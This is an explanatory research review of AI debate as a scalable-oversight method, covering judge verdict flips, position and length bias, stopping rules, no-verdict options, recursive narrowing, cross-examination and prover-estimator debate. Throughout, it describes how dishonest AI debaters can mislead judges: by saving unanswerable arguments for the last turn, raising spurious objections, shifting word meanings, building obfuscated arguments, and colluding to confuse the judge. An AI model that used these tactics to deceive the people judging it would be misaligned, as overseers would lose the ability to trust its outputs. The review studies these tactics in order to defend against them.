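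Another experiment suggests that a judge can change its verdict too rarely. The researchers kept Alice's model fixed and rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing her. Bob learned slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy for Bob to learn from, or that the judge stuck too firmly to its first assessment.

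Critics do not always keep a judge reliable. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, Alice's counterpart became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think their own results differed partly because Wells's team used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training began.

### Giving way to pressure

A judge should change its verdict when it learns an important fact, not just because somebody objects. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, researchers at Salesforce asked ten language models to answer classification questions, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%. If a judge reversed its verdict after every objection, however weak, the last debater to object would win.

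A debate may put less pressure on the judge than a direct challenge does. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that language models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user presented it as a follow-up to their answer than when they assessed both arguments together. A judge who reads a finished transcript also assesses the arguments together. But a judge who gives a verdict after each round and then hears it attacked is closer to a model being challenged by a user, so asking for repeated verdicts could itself cause flips.

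Judges can also change their verdicts under pressure from other judges. After some debates, Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts. Outnumbered judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time when the group was free to disagree, and 53.8% of the time when it had to reach a consensus. The debates were the same in both cases, so the demand for agreement probably caused most of the increase. The groups' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the consensus discussions.

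The human judges who discussed a debate with one another faced no such demand. About 10% of them changed their verdict during the discussion. Nearly equal numbers moved towards and away from the right answer, so accuracy stayed at about 62%, but average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100.

Carro and colleagues tested whether judges had learned something from a debate by asking 89 people about a related claim that the debaters did not discuss. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, then have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had only yielded to a forceful debater would have no particular reason to get this right. After the debate, 58.4% chose the correct statement, which was not significantly better than guessing.

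### Position, length and chance

AI judges can reverse their verdicts without seeing any new arguments. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read every debate twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time. A judge who responded only to the arguments would pick the same answer both times, but the AI judges sometimes didn't. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the strongest bias towards one position in the order, while GPT-4-Turbo's bias was about as small as that of the human judges.

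They expected GPT-4-Turbo to be unsure in the debates where the swap changed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in these debates, but in 25% of them it was more than 98% confident. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict would stay the same if the layout changed.

These swaps don't measure what a debater gains by replying last, and neither did Suttle and Lillis's reordering of legal arguments. Carro and colleagues found a second-speaker bias in 2025, but their debaters took turns, so the bias may reflect both the position of the text and the chance to reply.

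Length is another source of bias. Khan and colleagues found that debaters had more success with GPT-4-Turbo as judge when asked for 200 or 300 words per argument instead of 100. Two debaters writing equally long statements would share this advantage, but adding rounds still gives the judge more to read. If a weak judge loses accuracy in later rounds, the cause may be the amount of text rather than the arguments.

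An AI judge's verdict can also change by chance, because the judge can give different answers to the same transcript. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three votes from GPT-4-Turbo, its errors fell by 19%. If a judge gave its usual answer to each question 72% of the time, as the small model in the legal study did on average, two identical requests would produce different answers about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). Over six rounds of debate that added nothing, its verdict would appear to flip about twice on average.

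### Flips that nobody has counted

No published study appears to have run long debates between strong current models and counted how often the verdict flips. Khan and colleagues ran up to six rounds, but with models from 2023, and they measured only accuracy. Carro and colleagues ran three rounds with a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and recorded one verdict before the debate and one after. The debates that Kenton and colleagues used for training had at most three statements and a single verdict. The 2023 experiment with human debaters recorded credences at every turn, but its judges had a reason to keep debates short.

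The missing measurement would be fairly simple to make with AI judges. Researchers could take finished transcripts, cut each one off after every statement, and ask a new copy of the judge for its credence each time. No copy would have given an earlier verdict that could influence its answer. Asking several copies about the same shortened transcript would show how many flips to expect by chance, and swapping the order of the answers would show how many depend on position. Researchers could also use these credences to run the test for excess movement.

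Researchers could test which of the remaining flips depend on content by replacing a statement with one of the same length that objects just as firmly but adds no new fact or reasoning. If the verdict flips as often as with the original, the judge is probably responding to the act of objecting rather than to the content. This test would work on the 2024 debates as well as new ones, and could show whether GPT-4-Turbo's flat curve came from stable verdicts.

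The measurement is harder with human judges, who can't forget what they have read. A person who gives an opinion after every statement may feel bound to defend it, which would make verdicts look more stable than they are. Using a different person for each length of transcript avoids this, but then some of the variation in verdicts will come from differences between people. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, combining the verdicts of several human judges raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so individual judges must often have disagreed about the same question. A study that used new people at each length would therefore need several for every shortened transcript, and a ten-round debate has twenty statements after which the verdict could flip.

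## Stopping rules, stability tests and the option of no verdict

The simplest remedies for a judge who keeps switching sides are to change when the judge gives a verdict or to allow the judge to give none. Neither requires changing the debaters or their arguments.

### What a known last turn rewards

A debater who knows which statement will be the last can save an argument for it. The argument doesn't have to be good, as long as the opponent would need another turn to answer it. In Dana's case, Bob's news about engineering work on the railway won't help him much if Alice can reply that the work starts at ten in the evening. If the debate has ten statements and Bob makes the tenth, he should keep the news until then. Alice can protect herself only by answering the point before he makes it, which uses up one of her statements and may raise a doubt the judge never had.

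Competitive debating often bans new arguments from the closing speeches. This guarantees a reply to most points, but debaters still know which turn is the last one that allows new arguments, and they can save an argument for that turn.

Another repair is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can react to the other. Take the stairwell with four switches, all up, and a judge who expects switches to be down. Alice argues that the light is on and Bob, correctly, that it is off. Each makes a single statement, which either reveals a switch or mentions the carpet, and they have different switches to choose from. The judge's final credence in "on" is then:

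| | Bob mentions the carpet | Bob reveals a switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice mentions the carpet** | 0.295 | 0.756 |
| **Alice reveals a switch** | 0.756 | 0.18 |

Alice wants exactly one of them to reveal a switch, and Bob wants both or neither to do so. Each would gain by predicting the other's choice, so both need to be unpredictable. With perfect play, each reveals a switch with probability 4/9. The rule removes the advantage of speaking last, but the judge's credence then averages exactly 0.5 and the verdict is wrong 49% of the time, almost as often as a coin toss would be.

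Carro and colleagues used simultaneous statements in 2026, but without verdicts between rounds, their results can't show whether the format made verdicts more stable.

### Ending at random

If the debate may end after any statement, a debater who saves an argument risks never using it. Suppose the stairwell debate ends after each statement with a fixed probability, and the winner is whoever the verdict favours at that point. Alice starts behind, so she reveals a switch as soon as she can. Bob is now behind and reveals the second for the same reason. Alice reveals the third and Bob the fourth, which settles the matter in his favour. The verdict is wrong only if the debate ends just after one of Alice's two revelations. Let δ be the probability that the debate continues after each statement. The chance of a wrong verdict is

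(1 − δ)(1 + δ²) if Alice speaks first, and (1 − δ)(δ + δ³) if Bob does.

The table compares this with a fixed limit, averaging over the two speaking orders.

| Length of debate | Wrong verdicts with a fixed limit | Wrong verdicts with a random end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 statements (on average, for the random end) | 50% | 34% |
| 10 statements (on average, for the random end) | 0% | 17% |

Ending a debate at random helps when the fixed limit is too short for either debater to present the whole case alone. When the limit is long enough, a random end does harm because it cuts off some debates that would have reached the right answer. It also does little when the debaters can keep answering each other indefinitely. If each statement flips the verdict to the speaker's side, the first speaker wins with probability 1 / (1 + δ), where δ is the chance that the debate continues after each statement. This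 probability is 0.53 when debates last ten statements on average, and it gets closer to a half as the average length grows.

Ending the debate at a random point helps researchers see instability, because perfect debaters have to act on it immediately and the reversals show up in the transcript. With a fixed limit, they would hide the instability until the final statement.

Economists often end repeated games in the laboratory at random, because knowing which round is last can change how people play from the start. Khan, Carro and Kenton's teams all fixed the length of their debates in advance. The 2023 story experiment came closer to a random end by letting the judge choose when to stop, but the debaters could see the judge's credence and so could probably guess when that would be. Judges there made mistakes by stopping too soon, which suggests that an unpredictable end doesn't protect the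 right of reply.

### Stopping when opinions stop moving

A third approach is to stop the debate once the verdicts stop changing. The most developed version is in Hu, Tan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025). Their debates have no opposing sides. Seven copies of a language model each judge the same item, for instance which of two chatbot answers is better. Each copy then reads the others' judgments and reasoning and judges again, for up to ten rounds. A majority vote decides the final answer.

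The stopping test looks at a whole set of questions at once, in these steps:

1. After round t, count how many of the seven judges are right on each question. This gives a score S from 0 to 7 for every question.
2. Fit a curve to these scores. The model assumes that each question has its own hidden rate ψ, the probability that a judge gets it right. A Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, describes how ψ varies between questions. Given ψ, each judge is right or wrong independently. The resulting distribution of S is called a Beta-Binomial.
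3. Use a mixture of two such distributions, because the questions tend to split into those that nearly all the judges get right and those that nearly all get wrong:

   S ~ w × BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(7, α₂, β₂).

   Here w is the weight of the first group. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation estimates the five parameters afresh in each round, by alternately assigning questions to the two groups and refitting each group's curve.
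4. Compare the fitted distribution of ψ with the one from the round before. If Fₜ(ψ) is the share of questions with a rate of at most ψ, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

   Dₜ = max over ψ of |Fₜ(ψ) − Fₜ₋₁(ψ)|.
5. Stop when Dₜ is below 0.05 in two consecutive rounds.

A statistic of 0.05 means that the share of questions below any given rate has moved by no more than five percentage points. Requiring two quiet rounds helps avoid stopping too early. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on one set of questions about images, the statistic fell below 0.05 by the third round, rose again, and did not stay below 0.05 until the sixth.

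Across 22 combinations of model and question set, the test stopped the debates after two to eight rounds, and after about five on average. Accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than with the full ten rounds. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model in the study:

| Question set | Vote without debate | Three rounds | Adaptive stop | Up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
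| BIG-Bench (is a statement about sport plausible?) | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% after 4 rounds | 82.3% |
| JudgeBench (which response is better?) | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% after 6 | 68.1% |
| LLMBar (which response follows the instruction?) | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% after 5 | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA (which answer is true?) | 72.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% after 5 | 74.3% |
| MLLM-Judge (responses about images) | 68.0% | 68.2% | 68.6% after 5 | 69.3% |
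| JudgeAnything (responses about images) | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% after 8 | 85.7% |

Every adaptive run in this comparison lasted longer than three rounds, although Hu and colleagues say that the adaptive rule matches or beats a fixed three rounds while using fewer rounds. The gain in accuracy was at most 0.6 points, and the reported margins of error are between 2 and 6 points. Each extra round adds seven model calls per question, with longer prompts because they include the other judges' reasoning. On JudgeBench, stopping after six rounds takes 21 more calls per question than stopping after three and 28 fewer than stopping after ten. JudgeBench items are also among the longest. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, they took 1,321 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, compared with 107 for BIG-Bench items.

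The threshold largely determines how long the debate runs. On JudgeBench, a threshold of 0.01 never stopped the debate within ten rounds, 0.02 stopped it after eight, 0.05 after six and 0.2 after four. Hu and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.05 and 0.1 as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation.

### What the stability test cannot detect

The test counts right answers, so it needs an answer key, but debate is meant for questions without one. Researchers could instead count how many judges choose answer A, or they could pick a number of rounds using questions with known answers and then use that number for other questions. The second option assumes that verdicts settle about as quickly on the new questions as on the old ones, which is doubtful if the new ones are harder.

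The test also gives one stopping round for a whole set of questions. Like average accuracy, its statistic can hide flips that cancel out. If all seven judges switched from right to wrong on 30 questions and from wrong to right on another 30, the statistic would still be 0.

Opinions that have stabilized may still be wrong. Gemma-3-4B met the stability condition on TruthfulQA after five rounds, with 41.5% of its answers correct. Each question had one true answer and two false ones, so guessing would have scored about 33%. In JudgeBench debates, most groups had either seven correct answers or none by the second round.

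A simpler rule is to stop as soon as every participant gives an acceptable answer. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) stopped once an evaluator rated all the models' answers safe. This saved 46% of the model calls, but they found that models could later give unsafe answers if the discussion continued.

### Models that argue until they agree

Hu's team built on an approach that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Du's team noted that agreement isn't guaranteed in theory, but found that the models usually agreed within a few rounds, sometimes on a wrong answer. Prompts that made the models more "stubborn" about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers, so quick agreement came partly from the models' willingness to give way.

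Theorists disagree about whether this kind of discussion should improve answers. Hu and colleagues prove that accuracy rises with every round if at least one model starts with sound reasoning and several other conditions hold, including that the models' responses are independent once the interpretation of the question is fixed. *Debate or Vote* (2025) instead models each participant's belief in the right answer as a martingale, so discussion does not raise that belief on average, and most of the benefit comes from taking a majority vote.

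A bag of coloured balls shows how beliefs can settle without improving. The bag starts with one red ball and one blue, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls is certain to converge, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. But the share is equally likely to converge to any value between 0 and 1, and its expected value stays at one half. If red stands for the right answer, the group becomes more settled but no more likely to be right.

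The results from Hu's team don't fully fit either theory. Debate of up to ten rounds beat a simple majority vote in 15 of the 22 combinations, tied in one and did worse in six. The largest gain was 4.1 percentage points, and the largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench. Any loss should not happen if accuracy rises every round, so the conditions of the proof evidently don't always hold, perhaps because copies of one model share mistakes.

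Longer discussions can also get stuck. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had two small models discuss whether someone's behaviour in a story would be acceptable in a given country. A larger model decided if the two still disagreed. For one pair, LLaMA-3 and Gemma-2, the researchers varied the length from one to five rounds. Final accuracy never exceeded the 79.7% reached after one round, and was 79.5% after five. LLaMA-3's own accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.1%, mainly because it got stuck in what Ki and colleagues call "dead loops", where the discussion stopped progressing. A rule that ends the discussion once opinions stop changing could treat such a loop as a settled answer.

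In the most recent study of this kind, *When Order Matters* (2026), Xu, Hooi and Qiao had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model take turns answering questions from four reasoning tests. They set debates at four rounds because agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by then in a pilot. In the main experiments, 99.9% of debates ended with a majority, though with three participants this requires only two to agree.

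They also found that the first speaker had the most influence. When the stronger model spoke after the two weaker ones, it swayed the group much less often and the final answers were less accurate. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy, much as stubbornness had helped in 2023.

### Why agreement among partners says little about opponents

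When AIs work as partners, speaking first is an advantage because the others tend to adopt what they have already heard. In Kovařík and Carey's model, where debaters are opponents, speaking last is an advantage. These results are compatible because partners want to reach a shared answer, while opponents want to defeat each other. A discussion among partners ends when nobody objects any longer, but a losing opponent has good reason to keep objecting.

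Partners also have no reason to hide anything, so one that knows a fact that would change the answer will normally mention it straight away. A few quiet rounds are therefore some evidence that nobody has anything to add. In a contested debate, two quiet rounds could mean that a debater is saving an argument. Because the judge in a contested debate is not one of the speakers, the speakers' willingness to compromise doesn't show whether another argument would change the judge's mind.

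Hu and colleagues compared their cooperative debate method with an adversarial one, in which debaters argued for and against a position and a judge decided. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the adversarial version was less accurate than the cooperative one on all five question sets, and less accurate than a single model on four. On JudgeBench it scored 60.7%, compared with 68.1% for the cooperative debate. They suspect that giving the wrong side equal time gave it an equal chance to persuade the judge. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the judge's verdict changed.

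A stopping rule based on movement in the judge's credence would also change how debaters behave. The side that is ahead would want the credence to stay still, so it would talk about irrelevant facts. The side that is behind could no longer save its best argument for the final round, because the debate might end sooner. Like the early-stopping bound for independent evidence, this rewards presenting strong points early. But a losing debater could prolong the debate by raising one small problem after another, each just large enough to move the judge's credence by more than the threshold. A cap on the number of rounds would prevent this, but debaters would again know which turn is the last.

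### Declaring that there is no verdict

If a debate hasn't settled by the end, the judge could decline to choose. Either the judge or a debater could declare the question undecidable in the time allotted. Whether it is undecidable depends on the length of the debate as well as the question, since the same question might be easy with twice as many statements.

A judge could declare no verdict whenever its credence ends near one half, but its credence is a poor guide to what the next argument would do. After three switches, for example, the stairwell judge is 90% confident in the wrong answer. A rule based on movement does better here. Suppose the judge gives no verdict if the final statement flipped it, and each debater prefers winning to no verdict and no verdict to losing. In the four-statement debate about the stairwell, the last speaker can then no longer win by flipping the judge at the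 end. With perfect play, the debate ends without a verdict in both speaking orders, so the rule prevents Bob's deserved win as well as Alice's undeserved one.

It can also withhold a verdict that has just settled. In an eight-statement debate where Bob speaks last, he needs his final statement to reveal the fourth switch. Nothing could reverse the verdict after that, but the judge would still decline to give it.

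Letting a debater make the declaration is riskier. Suppose the winner receives 1, the loser receives −1, and both receive 0 if there is no verdict. A debater who expects to win with probability p can expect 2p − 1 from continuing, which is worse than no verdict whenever p is below one half. A debater who expects to lose will therefore claim that the question is undecidable, whether or not it is, and few debates would produce a loser if one debater's claim were enough to end them.

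Some of these claims would be honest. In the example of the ten locked doors, the honest debater has time to show only five and is about to lose as a result. But a dishonest debater who knows of five locked doors and five open ones could make the same five statements and then the same claim. The judge cannot tell the two debaters apart without hearing more.

One way to hear more is to check a random sample of the claims. Suppose that a claim normally ends the debate with 0 for both sides, but that in one case out of ten the researchers run a much longer debate, in which the winner gains F points and the loser loses F. A debater who is certain to lose the longer debate expects −F/10 from making the claim and −1 from losing at once, so lying stops being worthwhile when F is more than 10. The honest debater with ten locked doors would welcome the check. However, the scheme works only if the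 longer debate settles on the truth, and it would subject training to rare, very large penalties.

Changing the reward for no verdict creates a different problem. Suppose both debaters receive 0.2, to encourage them to admit when a question is too hard. Together they now get 0.4 from an inconclusive debate and nothing from a decisive one, so the game is no longer zero-sum and they have a reason to collude. If each has between a 40% and a 60% chance of winning, both would rather confuse the judge than settle the question. Even a debater with a better case could benefit over many debates from confusing the judge, if the other side did the same when it had the better case.

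A penalty has the reverse effect. If both debaters lose 0.2 when there is no verdict, they share an interest in producing one, whether or not it is right. For instance, they could take turns conceding. Collusion of either kind may be easier in debate training than among people, because the two debaters are often copies of the same model and may arrive at the same strategy without communicating. Only a reward of 0 for no verdict removes the shared interest, and the losing debater still has an incentive to make false claims.

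A reward based on the judge's credence already includes a softer version of the no-verdict option. If Alice answers "certainly yes" and Bob "certainly no", Kovařík and Carey's formula gives Alice 2b − 1 and Bob 1 − 2b, where b is the judge's final credence in yes. A judge who ends at 0.5 therefore gives both of them 0 without having to declare "no verdict". The losing side can still gain by creating doubt, but only in proportion to how far the judge's credence moves, so there is no threshold at which a loss becomes a draw.

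Allowing no verdict also affects which questions a system learns from. Suppose a judge gets 75 out of 100 questions right when it has to answer them all. If it can decline, it answers 60 and gets 54 right. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, but the model in training receives no signal about which answer was better on the other 40. If the judge declines mostly on complicated questions, the model's answers to those questions will be corrected least.

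## Protocols that narrow the dispute to one claim

Debaters can also keep dividing their disagreement until it comes down to one small claim. The judge then rules only on that claim, without weighing the whole exchange. The judge's opinion before then doesn't affect the result, so there is no running verdict for new arguments to reverse.

### Halving the disagreement

Suppose the stairwell now has 16 switches. Ten are up, so the light is off, but Alice says an odd number are up and the light is on. Under the new rules, Bob can challenge any claim about a group of switches, and Alice must then make a claim about each half of the group. The judge checks that her two claims fit the one Bob challenged. The total number up is odd if exactly one half has an odd number up, and even otherwise.

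If Alice's claims about the two halves were both true, they would add up to a true total. So if her total is false, at least one of those claims must be false, and Bob challenges a false one.

| Challenge | Alice's false claim | What she says about the halves | Half that Bob challenges next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches 1–16: odd | 1–8 odd, 9–16 even | 9–16 |
| 2 | Switches 9–16: even | 9–12 even, 13–16 even | 9–12 |
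| 3 | Switches 9–12: even | 9–10 odd, 11–12 odd | 9–10 |
| 4 | Switches 9–10: odd | 9 up, 10 down | 10 |

The judge looks at switch 10, sees that it is up, and Bob wins. In feature debate, perfect play guaranteed the right answer only if each debater had time to reveal all 16 switches. Here, four challenges leave one switch to check, and a million switches would need only 20 challenges. If Alice's first claim had been true, she could have answered truthfully about every half, so no choice of halves would have led Bob to a false claim.

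The same rule limits stalling. A debater who raises an unlikely problem has to defend the claim that it has no fix, and the rest of the debate is only about that claim. If a fix exists, the debater loses and cannot raise another problem.

When the dispute is narrowed to one claim, a judge who misreads switch 10 gets the whole question wrong. Narrowing also relies on the honest debater knowing which half is false, and on each claim keeping the same meaning throughout. Both conditions caused problems when researchers tried the method with people.

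### Claims, objections and arbitration

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate rules that a team at OpenAI developed in the second half of 2019 and published in 2020. The team tested the rules on physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube that contains a large air bubble melts. It aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

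Their early debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, fell short of this even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore introduced a fixed structure:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. Each has 250 characters, including the claim the argument supports.
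2. Each then lists objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of that debater's argument, or challenge it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, where one side defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. A depth limit, which sets how many more rounds are possible, falls by one.
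5. When the limit reaches zero or nobody is challenging an objection, the judge arbitrates. The judge reads the transcript, concentrates on the last round, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the debate.

The rules don't specify which challenged objection to pursue. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose.

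In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects, and the next round is about the supporting claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The last round is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or one. The judge can easily check this without counting the primes up to 20.

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so a single clear lie could decide the debate. Spotting a lie is often easier than comparing the strength of two long cases.

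The depth limit can still affect the result. If a judge would favour the objection after two rounds and the original claim after three, the verdict still reverses, but as the debate moves down the tree of claims instead of as the transcript grows. Narrowing prevents these reversals only when it reaches a claim on which further arguments won't change the judge's decision.

Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what a judge should infer from a concession, because debaters may concede or challenge an objection for tactical reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning the debate might concede a false objection rather than stake the debate on an 80% chance of defeating it. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning would stake the debate on any objection that offered better odds.

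### Words that change their meaning

The team soon found a way for a dishonest debater to evade refutation. In a debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub.

The argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses. The remaining ice does displace more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together displace the same amount as before. If the opponent denies that the displacement increases, the debater can say that "the iceberg" means only the ice. If the opponent denies that the water spills over, the debater can say that it means the ice and air together. Each part of the argument is defensible on its own, but no single meaning makes both true.

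When words change meaning between the two halves, a false total no longer guarantees a false half, so the reasoning behind the switches fails. Judges can't simply penalise vague claims, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also have to be vague about something.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has only the information the opponent had when writing the disputed words, so it can't adapt its answer to later attacks. Each question and answer is limited to 200 characters, and the exchange takes place outside the main debate. The questioner can ask the same question several times and choose which answer to show the judge.

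In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy usually says no, the honest debater can accept that the ice displaces more water and attack the claim that the water spills over. If the copy usually says yes, the honest debater can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower by pointing out that part of it has floated away. If the answers vary, the judge can see the contradiction.

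The prime number example works the same way. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes in the range, but the argument has already counted 5 among the smaller primes. If it excludes 5, there is only one.

In theory, with perfect debaters, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The debaters can argue about a computation whose individual steps are too large to describe to the judge, because answers from earlier copies of the opponent fix the details that the transcript leaves out.

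### Cross-examining people

Human debaters can't be copied at an earlier point in a debate as AI systems easily can, so Barnes and colleagues designed substitutes for copying. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and the debaters replay the debate from there. Once they reach the end without going back again, each must have correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which has the same effect as fixing the answers in advance.

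This version depends on good faith because a losing debater could keep claiming to be surprised, and the debate would never finish. Even in good faith, it could take exponentially long if the two people keep misjudging what the other will say. The team considered this acceptable for research because they were imitating a mechanism that would not need good faith when used with AI systems.

Another version, which Barnes and colleagues had not tested, uses teams of two. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner answers the same question after reading only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which came from Bob's partner. A reader noticed that any team with less than an even chance of winning should demand this test immediately, because a blind guess is right half the time.

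Cross-examination might also make training unstable. A debater benefits if the opponent can't predict its answers, but its own copies must all give the same answers. If both debaters are copies of one model, anything that helps a debater's copies agree also helps the opponent predict them. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where teammates must choose the same move without any secret way to coordinate. They thought the game probably had no equilibrium, so the debaters' strategies might keep changing during training even if each debate ended with a clear ruling.

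### Flaws that nobody can find

Even with fixed meanings, an honest debater may not know which claim to challenge. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She believed it must, if friction is ignored, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

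An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. A standard example uses a number N with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that N is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. One debater, Alice, falsely claims that N is prime. When her opponent, Bob, objects, she splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which.

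If Bob picks a half at random each time, after ten challenges he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still disputing the range that contains the factor. In nearly every debate, he ends up challenging a true claim and loses. The judge rules correctly on that claim, and no further argument about it would change the ruling, but the debate still gives the wrong answer.

Letting Bob say "there is a mistake here somewhere" would not be enough, because he could say the same about any long, correct proof. A judge who believed him would reject sound arguments along with obfuscated ones.

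*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) proposed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a much more powerful opponent. These protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. Halving avoids this work because debaters can develop only the part they disagree about.

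### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the efficiency of narrowing without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Bob only has to state how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, must then show that he is wrong. In the version they revised in July 2026, the debate works as follows:

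1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with Bob's probability, and pays Alice a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims, whose answers together determine the answer to the claim.
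3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These new estimates imply a probability for the current claim, which may differ from the one Bob gave earlier. If Alice named the right direction, she gains an amount proportional to the difference on average. If she named the wrong direction, she loses it, and if she said "about right", nothing happens.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
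6. After d such rounds, the judge rules on the last claim. The ruling counts as 1 for true and 0 for false, and Alice gains or loses the difference between it and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. The stakes rise each round by a factor of ρ (rho), the same ρ used in the stability assumption.

Suppose Alice makes a true claim and supports it with three true subclaims, any two of which would be enough. There is one round before the judge's ruling, and ρ is 1.5. Bob can honestly give every claim a probability of 1, or he can dishonestly give the main claim 0.3. If he is dishonest, he can then either admit that the subclaims are true or understate them too. His best way to understate them is to say that there is a 30% chance that all three are true and a 70% chance that only one is. This gives each subclaim a probability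 of 0.533 and the main claim exactly 0.3.

| What Bob does | Alice's opening reward | From comparing Bob's estimates | From the judge's ruling | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest throughout | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Understates the main claim, then admits the subclaims | 0.133 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Understates the main claim and the subclaims | 0.133 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.600 |

Bob can reduce Alice's opening reward by understating the main claim, but he loses more later than she loses at the start. Spreading his error over three subclaims shrinks it from 0.7 to 0.467, but the stakes grow by the same factor, so he gains nothing by delaying when Alice catches him.

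Now suppose Alice falsely claims that N is prime. She splits the possible factors into 20 ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob knows from the fast test that N is not prime, so he gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says that one of the 20 ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be that range, so he gives a probability of 0.95 to the claim that any particular range has none. These estimates are consistent with the 0 he gave the main claim.

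Alice can't tell where the factor is either. If she picks a range and says that 0.95 is too low, she gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Bob would have lost almost every time under the halving rules, but here he can admit what he doesn't know without being penalised.

### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result for honest provers and another for dishonest ones. If Alice answers truthfully, knows the answers to all her subclaims and has an argument that meets the stability assumption, she can expect at least

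1 / ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is also a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. This limit does not depend on the stability assumption. Alice therefore earns most by answering correctly whenever she has a suitable argument.

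Both results are about averages over many questions. The reward from a single debate depends partly on chance, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the judge can always tell who is right. They deal with non-convergence by requiring only that the reward favour the truth on average, not that each debate reach a reliable verdict.

The proof of the result for dishonest provers gives Bob estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. If Alice can tell these estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts them in the direction she has exposed and repeats this until she no longer can. The number of corrections is limited, so Bob's strategy needs only limited computing power beyond Alice's.

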